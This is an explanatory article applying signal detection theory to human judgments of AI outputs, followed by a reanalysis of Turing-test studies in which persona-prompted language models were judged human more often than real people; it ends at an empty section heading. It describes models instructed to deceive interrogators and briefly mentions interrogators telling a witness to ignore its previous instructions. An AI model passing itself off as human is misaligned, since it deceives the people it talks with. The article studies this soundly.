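# Separating rater bias from real discrimination in human judgments of AI outputs

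## How signal detection theory separates discrimination from bias

Signal detection theory is a statistical model of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. It uses a person's record of right and wrong answers to estimate separately how well they can tell two kinds of case apart and how much evidence they require before answering "yes". Psychologists have applied it since the 1950s to hearing, memory, medical diagnosis and factory inspection. It also applies to people judging AI outputs, who have to decide whether an AI wrote a text, whether an answer contains an error, or whether a reply is harmful.

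AI developers and researchers depend on such raters in several places, most visibly in evaluation. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 conference papers on systems that generate language and found that 43% of those from 2025 had people rate the output. In the same year, 46% used a language model as the judge, but only 16% of that year's papers checked the model's verdicts against human ones. People also assign the labels used to train safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, which sort content into safe and unsafe.

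Human judgment also enters model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters approve of. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. The reward model learns any bias the raters share along with their knowledge. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process that also includes imitating example answers and practicing on problems with checkable solutions.

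Such leanings can be large. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to mental-health prompts with a shared rubric. Their scores differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Among lay raters, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, received scores from one end of the scale to the other. Such a gap might mean that the raters notice different things, or that they notice the same things but use different thresholds for scoring them.

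Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a rater can tell faulty answers from sound ones. A rater who calls every answer faulty will catch every error, and will score 100% on a set made up only of faulty answers. Adding sound answers to the set lowers the score, though the rater hasn't changed. To describe a rater, we therefore need to know how they judge both kinds of answer and have a way to combine the two results.

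### From radar to raters

The theory grew out of radar research, where an operator sees a blip on a noisy screen and has to decide whether it is a plane. A listener trying to detect a faint tone has much the same problem. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers in the 1950s on how an ideal detector would behave. Their colleague Spike Tanner applied the mathematics to the senses, and John Swets and David Green developed it into a general theory of detection. Earlier experimenters had measured a listener's sensitivity by the tones correctly reported, with rough corrections for tones reported when there were none. The new theory accounted for both correct and false reports in a single model.

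Other fields have had the same problem. In a 1949 address, the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). This was partly because they differed in how readily they called an image abnormal. The remedy was to have them read every image twice, first flagging freely and then re-examining the flagged images more cautiously. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty goods as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a growing reluctance to flag, so a remedy for failing eyesight or attention would not address it.

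### Two curves and a threshold

When a rater checks AI answers for errors, the signal, or property to flag, is an error. In signal detection theory, each answer gives the rater some amount of evidence, which can be pictured as a single number for how wrong the answer looks. Most correct answers look fine, but a few look odd because the subject is unfamiliar or the phrasing is clumsy. Incorrect answers vary too, but look more wrong on average. Plotted by frequency, the numbers for correct and incorrect answers form two overlapping bell curves. The rater sets a threshold and flags every answer above it.

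Flagging a faulty answer is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound answer is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of faulty answers that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound answers that the rater flags. These two rates determine the other two, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F, and raising it lowers both. A rater can raise H and lower F at the same time only if the curves for faulty and sound answers move further apart.

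Recovering the curves from the rates requires the function z, which converts a proportion into a distance. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on the axis of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The inverse function, Φ, converts a point on the axis into the proportion of the area to its left.

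Now place zero midway between the two curves and measure everything in standard deviations. Let d' (pronounced "d-prime") stand for the distance between the peaks. The curve for sound answers then has its peak at −d'/2 and the curve for faulty answers at +d'/2. Let c be the position of the threshold. The share of each curve that lies above c gives

H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d'/2 − c).

Applying z to both sides turns these into z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other removes c, and adding them removes d':

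d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity is the rater's sensitivity. When it is zero, the curves coincide and the rater performs at chance. The second is the criterion. When it is zero, the rater leans neither way. A positive value means the rater is reluctant to flag, and a negative value means the rater flags readily. The term "strict" can mislead, because a strict criterion requires a lot of evidence before a flag, and colleagues would call a reviewer who applies one lenient.

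Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives an example with 60 signal trials and 60 no-signal trials, which produce 47 hits and 21 false alarms. The hit rate is 0.783 and the false-alarm rate is 0.35. Their z values are 0.784 and −0.385, so d' is 1.17 and c is −0.20, a slight bias toward "yes". Landy reports c as 0.385 because he measures it from the peak of the no-signal curve instead of the midpoint between the two curves. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors drop the minus sign from the formula for c, so that a positive value means a bias toward "yes". Comparing published values of c therefore requires checking the reference point and the sign convention.

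An older measure of bias, β (beta), describes the same threshold by the heights of the curves. It is the height of the signal curve at the threshold divided by the height of the no-signal curve there. For two bell curves of equal width the ratio simplifies to

β = exp(d' × c).

A β of 1 is neutral, and larger values mean more reluctance to flag. In *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, Kornbrot (2005) prefers the logarithm of β because β is not symmetric around 1. Doubling the ratio moves β from 1 to 2, while halving it moves β only to 0.5. Most current work reports c instead. Stanislaw and Todorov say one reason is that β changes with sensitivity even when the threshold stays the same distance from the midpoint. When c is 1, a rater with a d' of 0.5 has a β of 1.6, and a rater with a d' of 3 has a β of 20.

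### Two raters with equal skill

Suppose two raters both have a d' of 1.5, but one is neutral (c = 0) and the other is reluctant (c = 1). The formulas give the neutral rater a hit rate of Φ(0.75), or 77%, and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−0.75), or 23%. The reluctant rater's hit rate is Φ(−0.25), or 40%, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−1.75), or 4%.

Accuracy combines these rates in proportions that depend on prevalence, the share p of items that have the signal:

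accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

The table compares the two raters with a third person who never flags anything.

| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, half the items faulty | Accuracy, 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (d' = 1.5, c = 0) | 77% | 23% | 77% | 77% |
| Reluctant (d' = 1.5, c = 1) | 40% | 4% | 68% | 93% |
| Never flags | 0% | 0% | 50% | 95% |

On the half-faulty set, the neutral rater's accuracy is nine points higher than the reluctant rater's. On the set with few faults, the reluctant rater's accuracy is sixteen points higher, but both are less accurate than a person who never flags anything and so shows no discrimination. A company that cared about accuracy and selected its raters on a balanced test would therefore rank them in the wrong order for work on mostly sound answers.

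Accuracy alone probably should not decide which rater to prefer, because it combines missed faults and false alarms into one figure. In a thousand answers of which 50 are faulty, the reluctant rater catches 20 faults and wrongly flags 38 sound answers, while the neutral rater catches 39 faults and wrongly flags 215. Someone who has to re-check every flagged answer may well prefer the reluctant rater, but someone more worried about undetected faults will prefer the neutral one.

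Balancing the set with equal numbers of faulty and sound items removes the advantage of never flagging, but the two raters still score 77% and 68% despite having the same d'. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate also gives them different scores, 55 points and 36. Stanislaw and Todorov list both measures among those that mix sensitivity with response bias.

### When a bias is rational

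In signal detection theory, "bias" means only that the rater's threshold lies away from the midpoint. This is not necessarily a fault, because there are often good reasons to put the threshold there.

The best position depends on prevalence and on the payoffs. Write V_H for the value of a hit and C_M for the cost of a miss, so that V_H + C_M is what the rater gains by flagging a faulty item instead of passing it. Likewise V_CR + C_FA, the value of a correct rejection plus the cost of a false alarm, is what the rater gains by passing a sound item instead of flagging it. Flagging pays when the probability of a fault, times the first sum, exceeds the probability of no fault, times the second. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a fault, in light of the evidence, as the odds before looking multiplied by the ratio of the two curves' heights. Putting these together, the rater who wants the highest expected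 value should flag whenever the ratio of heights exceeds

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)],

and since ln β = d' × c, the threshold belongs at

c* = ln(β*) / d'.

Landy gives the rule for β*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives it in an equivalent form and applies it to people who check AI-assisted work.

If both kinds of mistake matter equally in the set with 5% faulty items, β* is 19, and the best criterion for a rater with a d' of 1.5 is 1.96. This rater catches only 11% of the faults and almost never raises a false alarm. Their accuracy is 95.2%, the highest possible with that d', but only 0.2 percentage points above that of a person who never flags anything. When faults are rare, a rater who maximises accuracy therefore flags almost nothing.

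The best criterion changes with the stakes, so neither rater's criterion is wrong in general. If catching a fault matters 19 times as much as clearing a sound answer, that weight offsets the rarity of faults, and the neutral rater's criterion is best. If it matters about 4.2 times as much, the best criterion is 1, which is the reluctant rater's.

Prevalence and payoffs can favour different thresholds. In Landy's example of airport screening, bombs are very rare, which favours a high threshold, but missing one would be a catastrophe, which favours a low one. When experimenters make the prevalence or the payoffs lopsided, people usually move their threshold in the right direction but not as far as the formula's optimal value. Kornbrot calls this rational conservatism. One explanation in Landy's review is that people work with distorted probabilities. Another is that their thresholds are close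 to optimal, but for evidence that does not follow the bell curve.

The formula for c* divides by sensitivity, so two raters with the same aims and beliefs about prevalence should adopt different criteria if their sensitivity differs. With 5% faulty items and equal stakes, a rater whose d' is 3 should set c at 0.98 and will catch 70% of the faults. A rater whose d' is 0.75 should set c at 3.9, which in practice means never flagging an item. A difference in c between experts and novices therefore need not come from their attitudes towards AI.

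People shift their criteria in response to incentives, so the way a test is scored affects how they answer. Peh and colleagues point out that a checking test that counts only the errors found rewards suspicion, since a candidate can raise their score by doubting everything. They recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and scoring false alarms too.

The theory's separation of discrimination (d') from bias (c) can be tested, because changing the stated prevalence should move c but not d'. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models that had to say whether a text was AI-written. Telling the models that 80% of the texts came from AI, instead of 20%, moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it could not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under either instruction. In the 14 comparisons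 with no such one-sided answering in any condition, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while d' shifted reliably only three times, by 0.10 on average. The theory therefore held up well, though not perfectly, for these models. Unlike people, who tend to give the stated prevalence too little weight, five of six model families gave it too much after the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

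### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a rater's hit rate against their false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lax. Each point on the curve is the pair of rates at one criterion. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the rater flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the rater flags everything. If the rater performs at chance, the curve is the diagonal. Higher sensitivity bows the curve further towards the top left corner, where the rater catches every signal without a false alarm. The neutral and reluctant raters have the same sensitivity but different criteria, so they are at different points on the same curve.

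Researchers can trace the curve by changing the instructions, the payoffs or the prevalence from one block of items to the next and computing H and F for each block. Asking raters for graded answers takes less effort. Suppose raters choose among five responses from "surely sound" to "surely faulty". The researcher first counts only "surely faulty" as a flag and computes H and F, then counts the top two responses as flags, and so on. Five response levels give four points on the curve from a single session.

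The area under the curve (AUC) condenses it to one number that does not depend on any particular threshold. It runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect discrimination, and it has a concrete meaning. Draw one faulty and one sound item at random: the AUC is the probability that the faulty one looks more wrong to the rater. Under the two-curve model this probability follows from d'. The difference between the two pieces of evidence has a mean of d' and, because both vary independently, a standard deviation of √2. The faulty item looks worse whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

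AUC = Φ(d' / √2).

For the two raters with a d' of 1.5, the AUC is 0.86.

### Forced choice

The same reasoning describes a different kind of experiment. In a forced-choice task the rater sees two items, one of which has the signal, and must pick it: which of these two texts did an AI write? The sensible strategy is to choose the item with more evidence. The proportion of correct choices then equals the AUC, and turning the formula around gives

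d' = √2 × z(proportion correct).

A rater with a d' of 1.5 will be right 86% of the time in forced choice, but at most 77% of the time when judging items one at a time on a balanced set. The rater's ability to recognize AI text is the same in both cases. Percentages from the two designs are therefore comparable only after conversion to d' or AUC, and anyone who compares them directly may mistake a difference between tasks for a difference between people.

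Forced choice is useful for studying AI outputs because a rater who is reluctant to accuse anyone of using AI must still choose one of the two texts. Raters can still be biased towards a position, and Landy notes that people often favour one of the two places or time slots. To measure this bias, a researcher counts trials with the signal in second place as signal trials, computes the hit and false-alarm rates for the answer "second", and applies the formula for c. The result measures bias towards the first or second position, not towards "AI" or "human".

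Position preference also lowers the proportion correct. For example, a rater with a d' of 1.5 who favours the first position, with a c of 0.5 on this scale, picks correctly 94% of the time when the signal comes first and 71% when it comes second. The average is 83%, which the short formula converts to a d' of 1.33. Computing z(H) − z(F) from the separate rates and dividing by √2 recovers the true 1.5. Researchers can make this correction if they randomise the order and record it.

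Forced choice does not measure the criterion a rater uses for single items. A moderator or teacher usually has one text and has to decide whether to flag it, so their criterion affects how many innocent authors are accused. Studying these decisions requires the yes/no task, which is vulnerable to bias, because the bias is part of what needs to be measured. Preference comparisons in RLHF resemble forced choice, but they usually ask which output a person likes better. That question has no correct answer, so there is no proportion correct and the formula does not apply.

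### What the formulas assume

In *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*, Szalma and Hancock set out the assumptions behind standard signal detection theory. It assumes that the evidence for items without the signal follows a bell curve, that adding the signal shifts this curve along the axis without changing its width, and that the rater sets the threshold independently of the distance between the two curves. An output written to persuade can move the curves themselves by making wrong answers look sound.

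The assumption most likely to fail is that the two distributions have equal width, which Stanislaw and Todorov call particularly suspect. Faulty AI outputs may well vary more in how wrong they look than sound ones do, because some errors are obvious and others are easy to miss. When the widths differ, a d' computed from one pair of hit and false-alarm rates changes with the rater's criterion.

For example, suppose the curve for sound answers has a standard deviation of 1, the curve for faulty answers has one of 1.5, and the peaks are 1.5 apart. A rater whose threshold is 0.5 above the peak for sound answers has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, so the formula gives a d' of 1.17. If the threshold moves to 2 above that peak, the rates fall to 37% and 2%, and d' rises to 1.67. Measured sensitivity has increased by over 40%, although the rater has only become more cautious about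 calling answers faulty. Training that produced only this change would therefore appear to improve raters' skill, and training that only made them less cautious would appear to reduce it.

One pair of rates cannot reveal the problem, because two numbers are just enough to fix d' and c and leave nothing over to test the model. Confidence ratings can. If a researcher plots z(H) against z(F) for several thresholds, the model predicts a straight line. Its slope equals the standard deviation of the no-signal curve divided by that of the signal curve, so equal widths give a slope of 1. Szalma and Hancock advise against d' when the slope departs from 1. The area under the curve remains usable, through the formula

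AUC = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²)).

In the example the slope is 0.67, the intercept is 1 and the AUC is 0.80, wherever the rater puts the threshold.

The theory also requires all the evidence to lie on one dimension. A rater judging whether an AI wrote a text can weigh tone, factual slips and formatting without violating this requirement, as long as they combine them into one overall impression in the same way throughout. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives reason to doubt that raters do this when they rate quality, because the aspect that dominates may depend on what is salient at the moment. If one group of raters attends to style and another to facts, their criteria are positions on two different scales, and comparing c between the groups has little meaning.

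Finally, scoring a response as a hit or a false alarm requires a reference answer. This is often easy to get for authorship, since the experimenter knows where each text came from, but for errors it depends on how well an expert has checked. Suppose half the items in a set are faulty, and the reference answers are wrong at random for 10% of the items of each kind. The neutral rater's measured d' would then be 1.16 instead of 1.5, making the rater look less skilled. Mistakes that the expert and the rater share make the rater look more skilled, because when both accept the same fluent but false statement, the rater's miss is scored as a correct answer.

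Replies may not divide cleanly into harmful and harmless. Szalma and Hancock studied an extension called fuzzy signal detection theory for cases that belong partly to both classes. In their example from air traffic control, a conventional analysis counts aircraft within five nautical miles of each other as a conflict and treats a gap of six miles like any larger one. In the fuzzy version, each event and each response has a degree of membership between 0 and 1. This suits replies that are somewhat harmful, but someone still has to judge how harmful each one is.

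### Rates of 0 and 1

If a rater catches every fault or raises no false alarms, d' becomes infinite or undefined, because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. This happens often with AI outputs, because a careful test of one person may contain only a handful of planted errors.

A standard remedy is the log-linear correction. The researcher adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, adds 1 to the number of items of each kind, and then computes the rates. Suppose a rater catches all 20 faults and flags 2 of 20 sound answers. The corrected hit rate is 20.5/21, or 0.976, the corrected false-alarm rate is 2.5/21, or 0.119, and d' is 3.16. An alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items of that kind. Stanislaw and Todorov describe this alternative as more common but cite evidence that the log-linear correction may work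 better. Advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to every rater, even when neither rate is extreme, so that all scores are adjusted in the same way.

Neither correction adds information to the data. If the same rater had caught 200 of 200 faults and flagged 20 of 200 sound answers, the log-linear d' would be 4.08. The observed rates are the same in both cases, but the estimates differ by almost a whole standard deviation because the number of items differs. A very high d' from a short test therefore reflects the test's length as well as the rater's skill.

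Pooling several raters before computing the rates avoids the zeros but introduces another error. If we pool the neutral and the reluctant rater from the example above, with equal numbers of items from each, their joint hit rate is 59% and their joint false-alarm rate is 13%. This gives a d' of 1.33, although each rater's own d' is 1.5. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore restrict pooling to people with similar sensitivity and similar bias. That similarity is hard to check when each person has judged only a few items, so the usual solution is a multilevel model, which estimates all raters together with a separate criterion for each.

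## The Turing test: what a 73% win rate measures

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to pass as the person, and the interrogator then says which is which. The interrogator is a rater, the machine is the signal, and the game is a forced choice, so the formulas above apply directly.

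*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analyses 1,023 such games. The results first circulated in 2025. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as witness. Interrogators chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one they thought was human, how confident they were, and why. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

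Four systems played the machine: GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. All the language models received a prompt to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and these two models after testing five prompts and seven models, so the persona results reflect a selected prompt rather than a typical one.

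A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. The interrogator's proportion correct is therefore one minus the win rate, and the forced-choice formula converts that proportion into a d' for identifying the machine.

| Machine | Win rate | Games | d' for finding the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 254 | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 247 | −0.21 |
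| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 123 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 141 | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 133 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 125 | 1.14 |

These d' values are calculated from the published percentages, and using the raw counts instead changes them by at most 0.03. Interrogators could tell ELIZA and GPT-4o from people moderately well. Adding the persona moved GPT-4.5's d' from half a standard deviation on the side of zero where interrogators usually identify the human correctly to almost a full standard deviation on the side where they usually pick the model instead.

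### Worse than chance

As Jones and Bergen describe the test, a machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell it from a person. Interrogators who could not tell the difference would be right 50% of the time, with a d' of zero, but against GPT-4.5 with the persona they were right only 27% of the time. Guessing would produce a result this far from 50% over 254 games less than once in a billion tries.

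To be wrong so consistently, the interrogators must have picked up a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the people it played against, but taken it as evidence for the wrong witness. In the two-curve picture, where the scale is how machine-like a witness seems, a negative d' means that the machine's curve is centered lower than the people's. Someone who always gave the opposite of the interrogators' answers would have been right 73% of the time, equivalent to a d' of +0.87.

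Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, and how poorly it matches their idea of an AI. A machine can therefore beat real people by meeting those expectations better than they do. The interrogators' stated reasons support this explanation, since 27% were about linguistic style and 23% about the flow of the conversation, while far fewer were about knowledge or reasoning. Even ELIZA won some games this way, as when one interrogator doubted that an AI would be so rude.

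Jones and Bergen concede that GPT-4.5 might have failed a test of indistinguishability, because interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person. They reply that if two particular people competed as witnesses, one might well win most of the games through personality or manner of expression, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. I agree that a reliable difference need not be a difference in kind, but it is still a difference. Two people drawn at random would each win half the time on average, while GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games against a whole population of people. The result is strong evidence that the model can deceive people in a short chat, and it is also evidence against the claim that its conversation is the same as theirs.

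Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine should never outperform people at being human, so accuracy below 50% shows that the experiment was not performed correctly. That would follow if the machine were imitating the average participant, but a persona prompt gives it a particular character to play, who may be more convincing than average. Careless interrogators would not explain accuracy below 50% either, because they would guess, and guessing moves accuracy towards 50%. If interrogators had misunderstood the instructions and picked the machine on purpose, they would have done the same with ELIZA, but they identified it correctly 77% of the time.

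Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, provide direct evidence that the transcripts contained a usable difference. They gave 557 pairs of conversations from the same experiment to automated judges. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, picked the human correctly in 89% of pairs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78%. The original interrogators had been right in 55%. This figure averages 69% against machines without a persona and 40% against machines with one, so it does not show that they were merely guessing. Opus 4.6 also did worse when the machine had a persona, falling from 96% to 59%, while GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same. Hager and colleagues caution that the best judges are newer than the machines they judged and may have been trained on similar outputs. GPTZero uses statistical patterns in word choice, which are probably not what the interrogators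 noticed. Its success therefore shows that the two kinds of conversation differ, but not which difference misled people.

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reported the same mistake before GPT-4.5 existed. People who read transcripts of earlier Turing tests scored below chance overall, and they judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did the real people.

A negative d' should be easier to correct than a d' of zero, because the interrogator can already detect a difference between the witnesses and only needs to learn which one is human. The three-party test gave no feedback after each round, so interrogators had no chance to learn this. The average may also combine a minority who read the signs correctly with a majority who read them backwards. The data are not enough to tell, because each interrogator met the GPT-4.5 persona only once.

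LLaMa's overall win rate of 56% similarly combines 65% among Prolific workers with 45% among undergraduates, or d' values of −0.53 and +0.16. Only the Prolific rate differed reliably from chance. An average close to 50% may therefore mean that nobody can tell the witnesses apart, or that groups who can tell them apart disagree about which one is the machine.

### One witness at a time

In Jones and Bergen's earlier two-party tests, the interrogator talked to a single witness and had to say whether it was a person or a machine. This is a yes/no task, so the results depend on the interrogator's criterion as well as their ability to tell the two apart.

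Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a Turing test on a public website and analysed 4,730 games. Interrogators judged the best of many GPT-4 versions to be human in 49.7% of 855 games, and real people to be human in 66% of 793. Their better-controlled follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), randomly assigned 402 interrogators to one game each, about a hundred for each kind of witness. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. A later version under the same title, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), added a group of undergraduates, who judged GPT-4o, with the same prompt, to be human 77% of the time and real people 71%.

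In the 2024 test, judges labeled GPT-4 as AI 46% of the time (the hit rate) and real people as AI 33% of the time (the false-alarm rate), so d' is z(0.46) − z(0.33) = −0.10 + 0.44 = 0.34, and c is 0.27.

| Test | Machine | Machine called human | People called human | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, website | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 2023, website | ELIZA | 22% | 66% | 1.18 | −0.18 |
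| 2024, Prolific | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 2024, Prolific | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 2024, Prolific | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 1.21 | −0.17 |
| 2025, undergraduates | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | −0.19 | 0.65 |

The 2024 paper's title is too strong. Interrogators called GPT-4 human in 54% of games, which is close to chance, but they called real people human more often. Their discrimination was poor, though probably above zero. With a hundred games of each kind, the 95% margin on the d' of 0.34 is about ±0.35. The 2023 test had many more games and gave a d' of 0.42, with a margin of about ±0.12 if the games are treated as independent.

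We can learn almost nothing from a pass rate near 50% until we know how often interrogators call real people human. Suppose they call a machine human half the time. If they call 95% of real people human, d' is 1.64 and they are fairly good at spotting the machine. If they call half of real people human, d' is zero and they can't tell the two apart. If they call only 30% of real people human, d' is −0.52 and the machine is more convincing than the real people.

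The criterion can also inflate a pass rate. The undergraduates called GPT-4o human 77% of the time, but they called nearly everyone human. Interrogators with the same d' and a neutral criterion would have called GPT-4o human about 54% of the time, and the model would be expected to win about 55% of head-to-head games. GPT-4.5's 73% isn't inflated in this way because it came from direct comparisons, where a general tendency to answer "human" can't raise the model's win rate. Adjusting to a neutral criterion also lowers GPT-4's 2024 pass rate from 54% to 43%.

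The sign of c depends on which machine is being compared with people. Interrogators didn't know which machine they might face, so they could have only one threshold for all of them, and the false-alarm rate puts it 0.41 standard deviations above the peak of the curve for people. That is above the midpoint between people and the best GPT-4 prompt, so c is positive there, which means reluctance to answer "AI". ELIZA's curve lies further away, so the same threshold falls below the midpoint between people and ELIZA, and c is negative. The positive c for GPT-4 is therefore compatible with the general bias towards answering "AI" that Jones and Bergen remark on in their 2023 paper. That bias was also sensible on their website, since machines were the witnesses in 83% of the analysed games.

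On the 2023 site, which revealed the witness's identity after each round, accuracy rose for both human and machine witnesses as people played more games. Growing suspicion would have raised accuracy on machines and lowered it on humans, so this looks like a gain in discrimination, though people who kept playing may differ from those who stopped.

### Where to put the pass mark

Commentators have used at least three standards for passing. The oldest is a 30% pass rate, which comes from Turing's forecast that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this forecast was separate from his criterion. The standard is also undemanding, because a machine can meet it even if interrogators identify it 70% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of 0.74 in a three-party game. GPT-4.5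 without its persona comfortably exceeds it. With a single witness, a 30% pass rate fixes only the hit rate, so d' could be 0.94 if interrogators call 66% of real people human, or 2.17 if they call 95% human.

The 50% mark corresponds to a d' of zero in the three-party game, but it has no clear meaning by itself in the two-party game, for the reason above. Jones and Bergen noted in 2023 that a witness who said nothing could reach 50% if interrogators just guessed.

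In a two-party test, a machine reaches parity with humans when interrogators call it human as often as they call people human, which corresponds to a d' of zero. GPT-4 missed this standard in 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4o reached it with the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen worry that the standard may be unfair to machines, which have to deceive while people need only be honest. This would be a good objection if the test were meant to measure intelligence, but if the question is whether people can tell humans from machines, the machine's handicap is part of what the test should measure.

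Verdicts on the Turing test have depended more on the choice of pass mark than on the data. In 2023, Jones and Bergen called GPT-4's result ambiguous because it matched 50% but scored below people. In 2024 they adopted 50% as the pass mark and concluded that GPT-4 passed, although its d' was much the same as in 2023.

Under either criterion, 50% or parity, a machine passes when the study fails to find a difference, and a small or careless study will easily fail to find one. Jones and Bergen use ELIZA as a check. If interrogators can spot ELIZA in the same experiment, they are not all guessing, and the experiment can detect a difference. But ELIZA's d' is above 1, so the check shows only that the experiment can detect large differences, and the experiment could still miss a machine with a d' of 0.3. In the 2024 test, the credible range for GPT-4's pass rate was 44% to 63%.

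In the three-party paper, Jones and Bergen also tested whether the machines won significantly more than half their games, and called this a much stronger test of model ability. That is true for the ability to deceive, but winning more than half the games is evidence against indistinguishability, because every point above 50% moves d' further from zero.

### Objections and replications

The most common complaint is that five minutes is too short. Jones and Bergen responded with a preregistered replication, whose hypotheses they fixed in advance. In it, 205 Prolific workers played 396 fifteen-minute games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, so the replication used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of 150 games (d' = −0.33), LLaMa won 56% of 151 (d' = −0.20) and ELIZA won 17% of 95 (d' = 1.36).

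Tripling the time did not let people identify the persona-prompted machines, contrary to the objection. It may have helped a little. In five-minute conversations with Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate had been 65% and ELIZA's 27%. Both were lower in fifteen-minute conversations, though either drop could be due to chance. The fall from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% can't be attributed to the extra time, because the model also changed. Far longer conversations might still give different results. Rahimov and colleagues cite a three-party test by Temtsin and colleagues with no time limit, in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, but that was an older model.

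Others object that the models won because of the persona prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, that ELIZA's were also hand-written, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That seems right for deception, since anyone who wants to deceive people can write a prompt. But Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks of style can't be enough, because the machine must beat a real person each time. This is less convincing, because such a trick can win the comparison if interrogators judge both witnesses largely on style.

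The interrogators were also lay people with no reward for being right. Jones and Bergen found that no trait they measured, including knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use, predicted accuracy in both of their groups. A slightly better-informed sample is therefore less likely to have reversed the result, but they tested no specialists, and they list the effects of expertise, incentives and practice with feedback as open questions. Technique may matter more than background. Interrogators who typed something bizarre, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, were the most accurate, but few tried either approach, and those who did may already have been more skilful.

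Rahimov and colleagues also object to the procedure, in which people switched between the two roles, played repeated rounds against different machines, took no quiz on the instructions and earned no bonus. The lack of a bonus also matters for the human witnesses, because people with no stake in seeming human may give dull replies, and a machine's win rate depends on the people it competes with. In their own "enhanced" test, each player had one role, passed a quiz and could double a 50-cent fee if the interrogator chose correctly. They report that a language model that passed a simple two-minute test failed this one. The comparison can't show how much the interrogators' discrimination improved, because the partner in the simple test was always a machine, so there is no false-alarm rate from which to compute d'. The enhanced test also changed the format, length and pay at once.

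The original team ran the fifteen-minute replication, and the benchmark reuses that team's transcripts, so neither independently repeats the three-party result. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) collected new judgments from people and GPT models, but these were judgments of written responses, so the next section covers them with the other evidence on AI text.

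## Telling human from AI text: are the clues missing or missed?

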